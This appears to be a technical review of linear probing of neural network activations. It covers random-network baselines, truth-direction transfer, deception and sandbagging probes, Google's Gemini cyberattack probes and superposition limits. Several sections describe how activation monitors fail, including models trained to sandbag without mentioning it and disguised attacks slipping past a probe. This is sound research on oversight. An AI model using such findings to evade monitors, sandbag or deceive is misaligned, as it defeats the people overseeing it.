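An earlier set of pictures, each with one cartoon face, shows which properties can be decoded from a random network. A linear readout decoded the face's position, size and skin color about as well from untrained DINOv3 as from the trained network, with R² above 0.85. For eye color and the shape and spacing of the eyes and mouth, R² never exceeded 0.23 in the untrained network but was between 0.67 and 0.99 in the trained one. Large features change many pixels and can still be decoded after random layers, so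 probes for small details are a better test of training. With two faces in a picture, no property had an R² much above 0.45, even in the trained network. The linear readout evidently had trouble keeping each face's properties separate.

### Other networks and reversed results

Kutluozen and colleagues found the same pattern on SVG-World in six vision transformers trained on unlabeled images, image categories or captions. Reverse R² was between 0.145 and 0.235 higher in each trained network than in its untrained copy. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decoded positions better than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855), but positions explained less of its variance (0.169 against 0.257). A larger network may represent more properties besides position, so a lower reverse R² does not make it worse.

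Transfer gave less consistent results. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34, compared with 0.31 in its untrained copy. In ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, the correlation was higher in the untrained copy (0.46) than in the trained network (0.27). A direction can therefore transfer between styles even if the network has not learned it.

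A test on real photographs used 20,000 pictures of celebrities labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Trained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36 percent of the highest reverse R² possible for them, compared with 7 to 11 percent for untrained copies. This ceiling matters because the untrained networks' activity was nearly one- or two-dimensional, so their reverse R² could almost reach 1, while the trained networks could reach only 0.61 to 0.69.

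On three standard collections of pictures of single objects, the comparison often reversed. These are the results for DINOv3, with the trained network first and the average of five untrained copies second:

| Pictures | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

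Kutluozen and colleagues attribute the untrained networks' high scores to the simplicity of the pictures. When one object appears on a plain background, factors such as its size and color determine most of the pixel values, so a random network that stays close to its input will score well. This explanation fits 3D Shapes, where raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. It is incomplete for dSprites, where raw pixels score only 0.21 and the untrained network scores 0.61, so the random layers must somehow concentrate activity along the factors.

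Results also depend on how the experimenter expresses the factors as numbers. In the main analysis of 3D Shapes, which described cyclic factors by a sine and a cosine, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than that of its untrained copies. When each factor was a single number, it was 0.075 higher. The difference between trained and untrained networks changed sign with the description in two of the six pairs of transformer and collection. A ranking of networks by reverse R² therefore applies only to the coordinates used to compute it.

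### What the tests undervalue

Reverse R² depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the factors. Suppose a layer has two units that respond to an object's angle θ with cos θ and sin θ, so the angle completely determines the layer's activity. If θ runs evenly from 0 to 360 degrees and the experimenter predicts the units from θ itself, reverse R² is only 0.30, because a straight line fits the sine poorly and explains none of the variance in the cosine. If the experimenter uses cos θ and sin θ as the factors, reverse R² is 1. A low reverse R² can therefore make a factor look unimportant even when the network encodes it faithfully along a curved surface.

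The tests also treat variance as a measure of importance, but a network can rely on a property that produces little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained networks gave correct answers for both features on all new lists, using the same kind of linear output for each.

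The share of variance a feature explains does not measure its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5 percent. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. Teaching the networks the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the shares partly reflected the order of learning. Reverse R² would therefore make the hard feature look minor, although half of the network's task depends on it.

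The easy feature could also be decoded with at least 98 percent accuracy before any training. Here a forward probe would overstate training's effect on the easy feature, and reverse R² would underweight the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that comparisons with brains can underweight hard features in the same way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

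Low variance is an even greater problem under superposition, where a network packs many features into overlapping directions. Each feature may then account for only a small share of the variance, even if the network uses it reliably. Low scores on the variance tests therefore show that the chosen factors do not dominate the network's activity, but the network may still compute them.

### Does the transformer architecture favor linear readouts?

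Random features explain why probes can succeed on properties that a network does not use, but Saurez and colleagues give a reason to expect probes to succeed on properties that a transformer does use. Two important operations apply linear maps to the residual stream: the part of attention that copies information between tokens, and the final matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The same weights apply at every token position, so a feature that one of these maps reads must have a format that works in every context, whether the text says "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

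Their theorem applies to features that meet two conditions. The feature must have the same value in at least two different contexts, and a linear readout of the map's output must recover it everywhere:

**w**·**h**(c) = g(feature value in c)

for every context c, where **h**(c) is the hidden state and g assigns a number to each value. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, **w**·**h** is also the same, so the difference between the two hidden states lies in the null space of **w**. This is the basis for their claim that the feature stays in a fixed subspace.

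The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the second condition, because a fixed linear readout gives the feature a fixed direction by the definition of a projection. The condition can also hold for features that the network doesn't use. A transformer has far more possible tokens than hidden units, so some weighted sum of the token scores can normally reproduce any readout direction an experimenter finds. Any property that can be decoded exactly from an untrained transformer would also meet the condition, because an untrained transformer has the same kinds of linear maps.

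Saurez and colleagues come closer to explaining why such directions arise, with a separate argument based on limited capacity. They argue that because a model cannot give every token its own perpendicular direction, tokens with something in common should share directions, as "dog" and "cat" might share one for mammals. This assumes that each context involves only a few features, which keeps the interference from sharing low.

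They also predict that a word's hidden state points along the direction for its meaning. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the state for a class name with the states for sentences that describe members of the class without naming it. Across four sets of sentences, the name was more similar to its own class than to the others in 86 to 98 percent of attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. When they used the names as readout directions, without any training, they identified the right country out of five 83 percent of the time and the right emotion out of six 52 percent of the time. These scores are well above chance, though somewhat inflated because they come from the best attention head for each task. The directions come from the model's own response to a word, so they are not artefacts of fitting a flexible probe, although word associations already present in the token vectors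 could contribute to the results.

The results of the experiment on division modulo 97 also varied more between networks than the average scores suggest. Some networks with a nonlinear final stage still arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes succeeded on those networks. A network with a nonlinear readout can therefore use a format that linear probes cannot read, but it does not have to.

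The architectural argument applies least to features that act through nonlinear steps. Saurez and colleagues give the example of the part of attention that determines which tokens to copy from, where the model multiplies two projections of the residual stream. They also leave open when a feature occupies a single direction and when it needs several dimensions.

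## Carrying a direction to new data in language models

People who monitor a language model with a probe train the probe on labeled texts, then run it on unlabeled ones. For example, they might train a probe for lying on a few thousand staged lies and then run it on a real conversation. In practice, then, the probe has to work on new texts without retraining. A fixed readout can fail on new data when the axes of the units change, as in face cells, or when only the drawing style of the pictures changes, as in DINOv3. In language models, researchers have mostly studied probes for truth and deception, and their results range from near-perfect transfer to complete reversal.

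### The angle between two directions

Suppose a probe is trained to separate true from false statements about cities and then tested on statements about arithmetic. Let **u**₁ be the mean activation for true city statements minus the mean for false ones, and let **u**₂ be the same difference for arithmetic. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call the cosine of the angle between two such vectors the abstraction score, α. A score of 1 means that the mean activations for true and false statements differ in the same direction for both topics.

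If the probe uses **u**₁ as its readout direction, the average projections of true and false arithmetic statements are α|**u**₂| apart. A threshold halfway between them is α|**u**₂|/2 from each. If the projections within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of statements on the wrong side of the threshold is

error = Φ(−α|**u**₂| / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If |**u**₂| is 4σ, the error is 2 percent when α is 1, 16 percent when α is 0.5 and 50 percent when α is 0. A negative α reverses the probe, so at −0.5 it gets 84 percent of the statements wrong.

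The formula can overstate the probe's performance because it uses the new data to set the threshold. In practice, the threshold comes from the training texts and may not suit the new ones, even when α is 1.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide idealized networks, two common nonlinear functions cannot raise a positive α and usually lower it. They tried to exploit this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, using 18 bilingual contrasts such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the activations they read raised α for all 18 contrasts, but it raised the probes' transfer accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

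### Why ordinary cosine misleads

Researchers often compare the weight vectors of two probes instead of differences of means, but the cosine between weight vectors can be badly misleading. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. But the projections onto them have a covariance of 100 − 1 = 99 and a variance of 101 each, so they correlate at 99/101, or about 0.98. The two probes would rank almost any set of texts alike because both projections mostly depend on the first feature.

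Conversely, two probes with nearly the same direction can give uncorrelated outputs. With the same features, the directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but their projections have a covariance of −100 + 100 = 0.

The remedy is the covariance-weighted cosine introduced earlier, which equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs:

cos_Σ(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ × **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂)

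Here **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) computed this measure for pairs of datasets of true and false text in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model. It explained 98 percent of the variance across pairs in how well a probe trained on one dataset did on the other, measured by AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly in fewer than 100 dimensions, so most of each weight vector lay in directions that hardly affect the probe's output.

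Ying and colleagues leave open why the relation is so tight, but some algebra explains most of it. If **w**₂ is the least-squares probe for the new dataset, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹**u**₂. Substituting this into the formula cancels Σ in the numerator and leaves, up to a constant for that dataset,

**w**₁·**u**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁)

This is the distance between the new class means along the old probe's direction, divided by the spread of the old probe's outputs. The error formula above depends on nearly the same ratio, and so does AUROC when the outputs are roughly normal, so the weighted cosine is nearly another measure of transfer. It can explain why a probe failed, but it can't predict performance on unlabeled texts, because computing **w**₂ requires labels from the new dataset, and those labels are enough to measure the AUROC directly.

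### Negation, arithmetic and counting

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained them on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Each set had 1,594 statements, half of them true. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onward were almost perfect on new plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

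A direction that tracked whether a city and a country belong together would separate true from false plain statements, but its relation to truth would reverse under negation. Paris and France belong together, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. Poulis and colleagues compared how much truth-related variance is explained by a polarity-dependent direction of this kind and by one that separates true from false regardless of negation. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent and the other about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the direction unaffected by negation dominated in later layers. An experimenter who tested only plain statements could easily have chosen layer 7 and mistaken the polarity-dependent direction for a general truth direction.

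One probe, trained at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred surprisingly broadly, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of city statement: plain, negated, and two facts joined by "and". The sums and city statements seem to share little topic or vocabulary. They do share other properties, such as how expected the end of a true statement is, so the result is evidence for a common direction, but that direction may not represent truth itself.

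Transfer failed when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, so the answer was readable. A probe trained on a two-city version, which the model can check by comparing two facts without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city task.

Even changing the prompt altered the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for simple city facts were almost orthogonal to the old ones, and probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Differently worded questions gave similar directions. With such a question in every prompt, the probe trained on sums scored 1.0 on the three kinds of city statement. Asking the model to judge a statement therefore seems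 to make the directions for different subjects more similar.

### One truth direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that there is no general direction. They had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained probes on the final activations to predict which answers were right. The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs, especially those involving mathematics or biology.

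In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the cosine similarity between two tasks' probes was usually below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 for two general-knowledge sets. Its correlation with transfer was 0.59. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15 percent of the units with nonzero weights.

This geometry is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates considerable overlap. Sparse probes also exaggerate differences, because when several units carry the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep only one, and small differences in the data determine which. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for three sets of test questions in five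 models and reports lower cosines, mostly within 0.17 of zero and never above 0.31. These too are ordinary cosines, which can be near zero even for probes that agree.

The transfer scores are the better evidence, since they do not depend on any choice of cosine. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, where they did substantially worse than probes trained on that task itself. Replacing them with a mixture of 16 small neural networks did not help, and no weighted sum of the six tasks' directions could match the seventh task's own probe. The probes' yes-or-no judgments were also unreliable on unseen tasks, accepting an average of 34 percent of the wrong answers, and at least 69 percent in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced the average to 9 percent, but the probes then recognized only 24 percent of the right answers.

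Ying and colleagues found much better transfer. They built five sets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethics set had 4,000 statements, and the others had about 1,200 each. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one set did well on the other four. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In the first, the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer after a supposed expert said they preferred it. This is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. The score on this second test doesn't fit a probe for literal truth, which should have scored near 0 because the labels were reversed,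 or a probe for breaking the instruction, which should have scored near 1.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues take this to show that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They propose a spectrum from directions that work in every domain to those that work in only one. To look for domain-specific directions, they repeatedly fitted a general direction and removed it from the activations. The directions that remained still classified statements in their own domain but performed close to chance in the others.

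A single direction can classify every domain even if the domains don't share a representation. Suppose that truth affects only the first coordinate in domain A and only the second in domain B, and that the other coordinate stays constant. The two domains' directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Azizian and colleagues found the same thing in their data, where a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the separate probes and about as well as the plain sum of their weights.

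The two groups therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. In both studies, one direction could work for every domain in its training data, but probes often failed on domains unlike those they were trained on. The evidence that domains share something is transfer to a domain left out of training, as happened among the five types of statement and from sums to cities, because a combination of unrelated directions cannot explain such transfer.

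The studies also measured different things, as Poulis and colleagues point out for this literature in general. Ying and colleagues' five main sets contain statements written by someone else, most of which the model could recognize as true or false. Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer was right. When a model answers wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, its activations may not mark the answer as false, and a probe has to rely on signs of uncertainty. Those signs may well differ between recalling a name and doing a calculation. The most reasonable reading is that these models have a partly general direction for the truth of simple statements and a much less general one for the correctness of their own answers.

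Further training can move the directions apart. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the statement types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. In two Qwen models, the same change appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so its size depends on the estimator as well as the model.

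### Deception probes on other deceptions

Deception probes get some of the highest scores in this field but transfer poorly to new data compared with most other probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one dataset, the model answered factual questions under instructions to be either honest or deliberately wrong. In another, it played deceptive characters. The third contained answers that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. The table gives AUROC for the largest model.

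| Training data | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes were essentially perfect within each dataset but usually no better than chance across datasets, and in two cases their predictions were strongly reversed. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, but average transfer did not improve, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failure.

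A probe's scores can reverse if it relies on a feature that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in another. Suppose lies in role-play raise a deception feature by 1 and a feature for theatrical language by 3, with equal noise in both. The difference of means is (1, 3). If lies in the second dataset raise deception by 1 but lower theatrical language by 1, the difference there is (1, −1), and α is −2/√20, or about −0.45. The probe would rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies, even though lying raises the deception feature by the same amount in both datasets.

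Another of Kumar's results indicates that the first probe was detecting the instruction to lie, or some state the instruction produces, rather than whether the answer was false. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to give a wrong one. In the two models Kumar checked, the probe scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. Such a probe could still help detect when a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but a model that deceives on its own initiative in a real conversation would have no such instruction in its prompt.

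The probe was also sensitive to style. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate or robot, and the average AUROC fell to 0.76 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average rose to 0.98 in both models. Kumar takes this as proof that the drop was entirely due to narrow training data.

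The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion for the largest model, because Kumar also changed the layer from 27 to 34. On the four unseen styles, the probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second. Most of the recovery therefore came without the extra styles, most likely because of the new layer. Adding the extra styles raised the score only from 0.92 to 0.98.

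### Text that gives the answer away

A monitor that reads activations is most useful when the text alone does not reveal the behavior. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

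They also trained models to show a behavior without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes for bias had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is about chance. These models also differ from ordinary ones in ways other than what they write, which could account for part of the drop. The filtering experiment does not have this problem, but it may remove tokens whose activations carry useful information besides the telltale words.

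A text-only baseline can miss this kind of dependence unless it includes everything in the model's input. In Kumar's first dataset, a classifier that used only word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.56, but it left out the prompt, which contained the telltale text. Attention can carry information from the instructions in the prompt to the last token of the answer, where Kumar read the activations, so the classifier's low scores don't show that the probe had found something hidden.

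### Choosing a subspace

In the example with theatrical language, discarding the second feature would leave a probe that transfers perfectly. Yoo and Skapars tried this with real activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained probes on deceptive role-play and tested them on sandbagging and on two datasets in which a simulated trader lies about insider trading. They first reduced the activations to the 100 leading principal components of the role-play data, then searched for a smaller set of components.

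The search added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on labeled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-play. On average, the search kept 8 to 15 components. The table compares the result with probes that used all the activations and with probes trained on the target dataset.

| Target | All activations | Best components | Trained on the target |
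|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Transfer to the other insider-trading dataset was already good, with an AUROC of 0.87. On the two harder targets, choosing the same number of components by highest variance or by largest weight in the role-play probe worked much less well. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transfers, but ordinary training missed it because it put too much weight on other components.

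The search used target labels, so it shows what is possible but can't be applied to unlabeled data. Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that uses no target data. A language model described each component from the role-play texts at its two extremes and rated how likely the contrast between them was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 components with the top rating raised AUROC to 0.88 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best components. On sandbagging, AUROC reached only 0.66, closing 25 percent of the gap. The method is promising, but it was tested with only one model and one training set, and the gain was smallest on the dataset least like role-play.

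### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read each request.

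The probes had to work on inputs very unlike their training data. Most of the 3,175 training examples were short requests, but some test prompts contained so much code that they were hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Other tests used conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table gives error rates with each probe's threshold set on separate validation data. The last column covers harmless conversations about security.

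| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
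| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The probes in the first two rows use the same readout direction. The second applies the first one's weights to each token, keeps a running average of the scores in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest average. It missed 1.7 percent of the long attacks, compared with 99.1 percent for the first probe. The direction evidently still responded to malicious text in long prompts, and the first probe failed because it averaged over the whole prompt.

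Suppose each token of a malicious request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the prompt's average score is above 0. A 100-token request in a 1,000-token prompt gives an average of 0.1, so the probe catches it. The same request in a 900,000-token prompt gives an average of about −0.999, so the probe misses it.

Taking the highest-scoring token has the opposite weakness, because a long prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance.

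The other architectures are designed to balance these errors. An attention probe averages over tokens with learned weights, but in long prompts the harmless tokens still outweighed the rest. MultiMax computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across tokens, and adds these values up. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one odd token has less influence. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further tests. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, produced a design that did about equally well.

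Training on long prompts solved the length problem without a new architecture, but it cost 22 times as much. For multi-turn attacks, none of the designs in the table had low error rates in both columns, possibly in part because only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks. The false-alarm rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set was apparently small and the differences measured on it are imprecise. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

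The rolling-window probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent when asked to classify them. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

These results are weaker evidence about linear probes in general than the first row suggests. The attention, MultiMax and rolling-window probes pass each activation through a small nonlinear network first, so they are not linear. Kramár and colleagues also report that their training setup suited larger probes. On a group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.94. A better-trained linear probe might have done well with rolling windows, but they did not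 report that combination.

### A fair transfer test

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether probes trained to grade language learners' essays transfer to new collections. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect grading and 0 is chance. Probes trained on all nine collections averaged 0.59 on new essays. The average fell to 0.38 when they left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it.

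They also trained a baseline on only essay length and average sentence and word length. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. The collections differed in topic, language and the writers' usual level, so a probe could get many grades right by identifying which collection an essay came from.

The following procedure combines their design with checks for the other failures described above.

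1. Collect several datasets that differ in the ways the probe will encounter in use, such as topic, length, style and prompt. Hold out each dataset in turn and train on the rest.
2. Choose the layer, the penalty, the subspace and the method of combining tokens without using the held-out dataset.
3. Apply the probe with its original scaling and threshold. Report AUROC and both kinds of error for each dataset separately, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5 and would look like chance.
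4. Train another probe on part of the held-out dataset and test it on the remainder. If this probe fails too, the property may not be linearly readable there, and the transfer score reveals little about the original direction.
5. Test a baseline that sees the same text as the model, including the prompt, and one that sees only simple properties such as length. Then remove the passages that reveal the label and test the probe again.
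6. Include examples that separate the property from its likely substitutes, such as negated statements or correct answers given under an instruction to lie.
7. If the probe fails, look at how it fails. A high AUROC with many errors points to the threshold, an AUROC near 0 to a reversed direction, and an AUROC near 0.5 to a direction unrelated to the property in the new data.

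## Information that a linear readout misses

A linear probe can fail to decode a property even when the activity fully determines it. This happens when a network stores so many features in one layer that they interfere with one another, or when it represents a quantity along a curve that no single direction can capture. A different kind of decoder can sometimes recover the information, but its success may come more from the decoder's own computation than from the network's.

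### Five features in a plane

Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) relates this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from a few measurements when most of its components are zero.

For a small example, suppose a layer has two units and five features, each either on or off. Every feature that is on adds an arrow of length 1 to the activity. The arrows **v**₁ to **v**₅ point 72 degrees apart, starting with **v**₁ = (1, 0). At most two features are on at once, which gives 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 possible states. These are some of them:

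| Features on | Activity | Is feature 1 on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 0.95) | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | (0.19, −0.59) | Yes |
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | No |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | No |

All 16 states fall on different points, so a decoder that stores these points can identify the features by picking the point nearest to the observed activity. The closest two points are 0.38 apart, so this works as long as noise moves the activity by less than 0.19.

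Yet no straight line separates the states with feature 1 from those without it. Such a line would have **v**₁ + **v**₃ and **v**₁ + **v**₄ on one side, so their midpoint, (0.19, 0), would be on that side too. But (0.19, 0) also lies between (0, 0) and (0.62, 0), which both lack feature 1, so it would have to be on the other side as well. A line can classify at most 14 of the 16 states correctly. One way to reach 14 is to count feature 1 as present whenever the first coordinate is above 0.8, which misses it when feature 3 or 4 is also on.

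These errors come from interference between features. When feature 1 is on, it contributes 1 to the projection onto **v**₁, but if feature 3 is also on, it adds −0.81 and the reading drops to 0.19. Features 2 and 5 add 0.31 each, so when both are on and feature 1 is off, the reading is 0.62. If only one feature were on at a time, the highest false reading would be 0.31 and the threshold of 0.8 would give no errors.

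An experimenter could easily overlook the problem, because the threshold of 0.8 classifies every training state correctly if the training data never combine feature 1 with feature 3 or 4. When those combinations appear later, the threshold misses feature 1 in both.

The nearest-point reader relies on each feature being fully on or off. If their strengths could vary, feature 1 at strength 0.62 would land on the same point as features 2 and 5 at full strength, and no reader could distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing every pair of features at every strength requires at least four dimensions.

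### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activity is a weighted sum of their directions, **h** = z₁**a**₁ + … + zₘ**a**ₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. They are linearly accessible if each also has a readout direction **b**ᵢ whose projection stays within some small error ε of zᵢ. In the plane, the five features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The projection is

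**b**ᵢ·**h** = zᵢ(**b**ᵢ·**a**ᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(**b**ᵢ·**a**ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active features and is the interference.

Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. Nonlinear methods can recover every feature's strength from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear readouts need at least on the order of k² log(m/k)/log k dimensions to work for every combination of active features. Giving each readout an offset and an activation function does not help much.

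The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k active features shift a reading in the same direction. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of around 1/√d, so the interference is then about k/√d, and d must grow with k² to keep it small. Usually some features raise the reading and others lower it, so the total is closer to √(k/d), and d only has to grow with k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this second case precise. For random directions, a given set of active features and no other noise, it is enough to have

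d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability that some reading is off by more than ε. With a million features, 20 of them active, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 of a typical language model's hidden layer. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination needs almost 90,000. Neither figure is a strict minimum, but the gap shows how a probe can be right about nearly all texts and still fail on particular combinations of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that the worst-case bound does not settle how accurate a readout is on average.

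### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested what happens when familiar features occur together for the first time. In a three-feature version of their design, the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. A probe for feature 1 can do well in training by relying partly on feature 2, but this doesn't help on the test data.

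The full simulations had between 50 and 10,000 features. Only a few were active in each example, with random strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed linear map compressed the features into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

They compared linear probes with two ways of recovering the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Its encoder computes all the strengths in one step, usually as a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Sparse inference instead solves a new problem for every input, by finding the strengths **z** that minimize

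½|**h** − D**z**|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second favors explanations that use few features. The algorithm, called FISTA, starts with every strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to improve the reconstruction and sets the smallest back to zero.

This method would misread the five-feature example. Features 2 and 5 at strength 1 produce the point (0.62, 0), but the method would attribute it to feature 1 at strength 0.62 because that explanation has a smaller penalty. The method needs enough dimensions for such coincidences to be rare.

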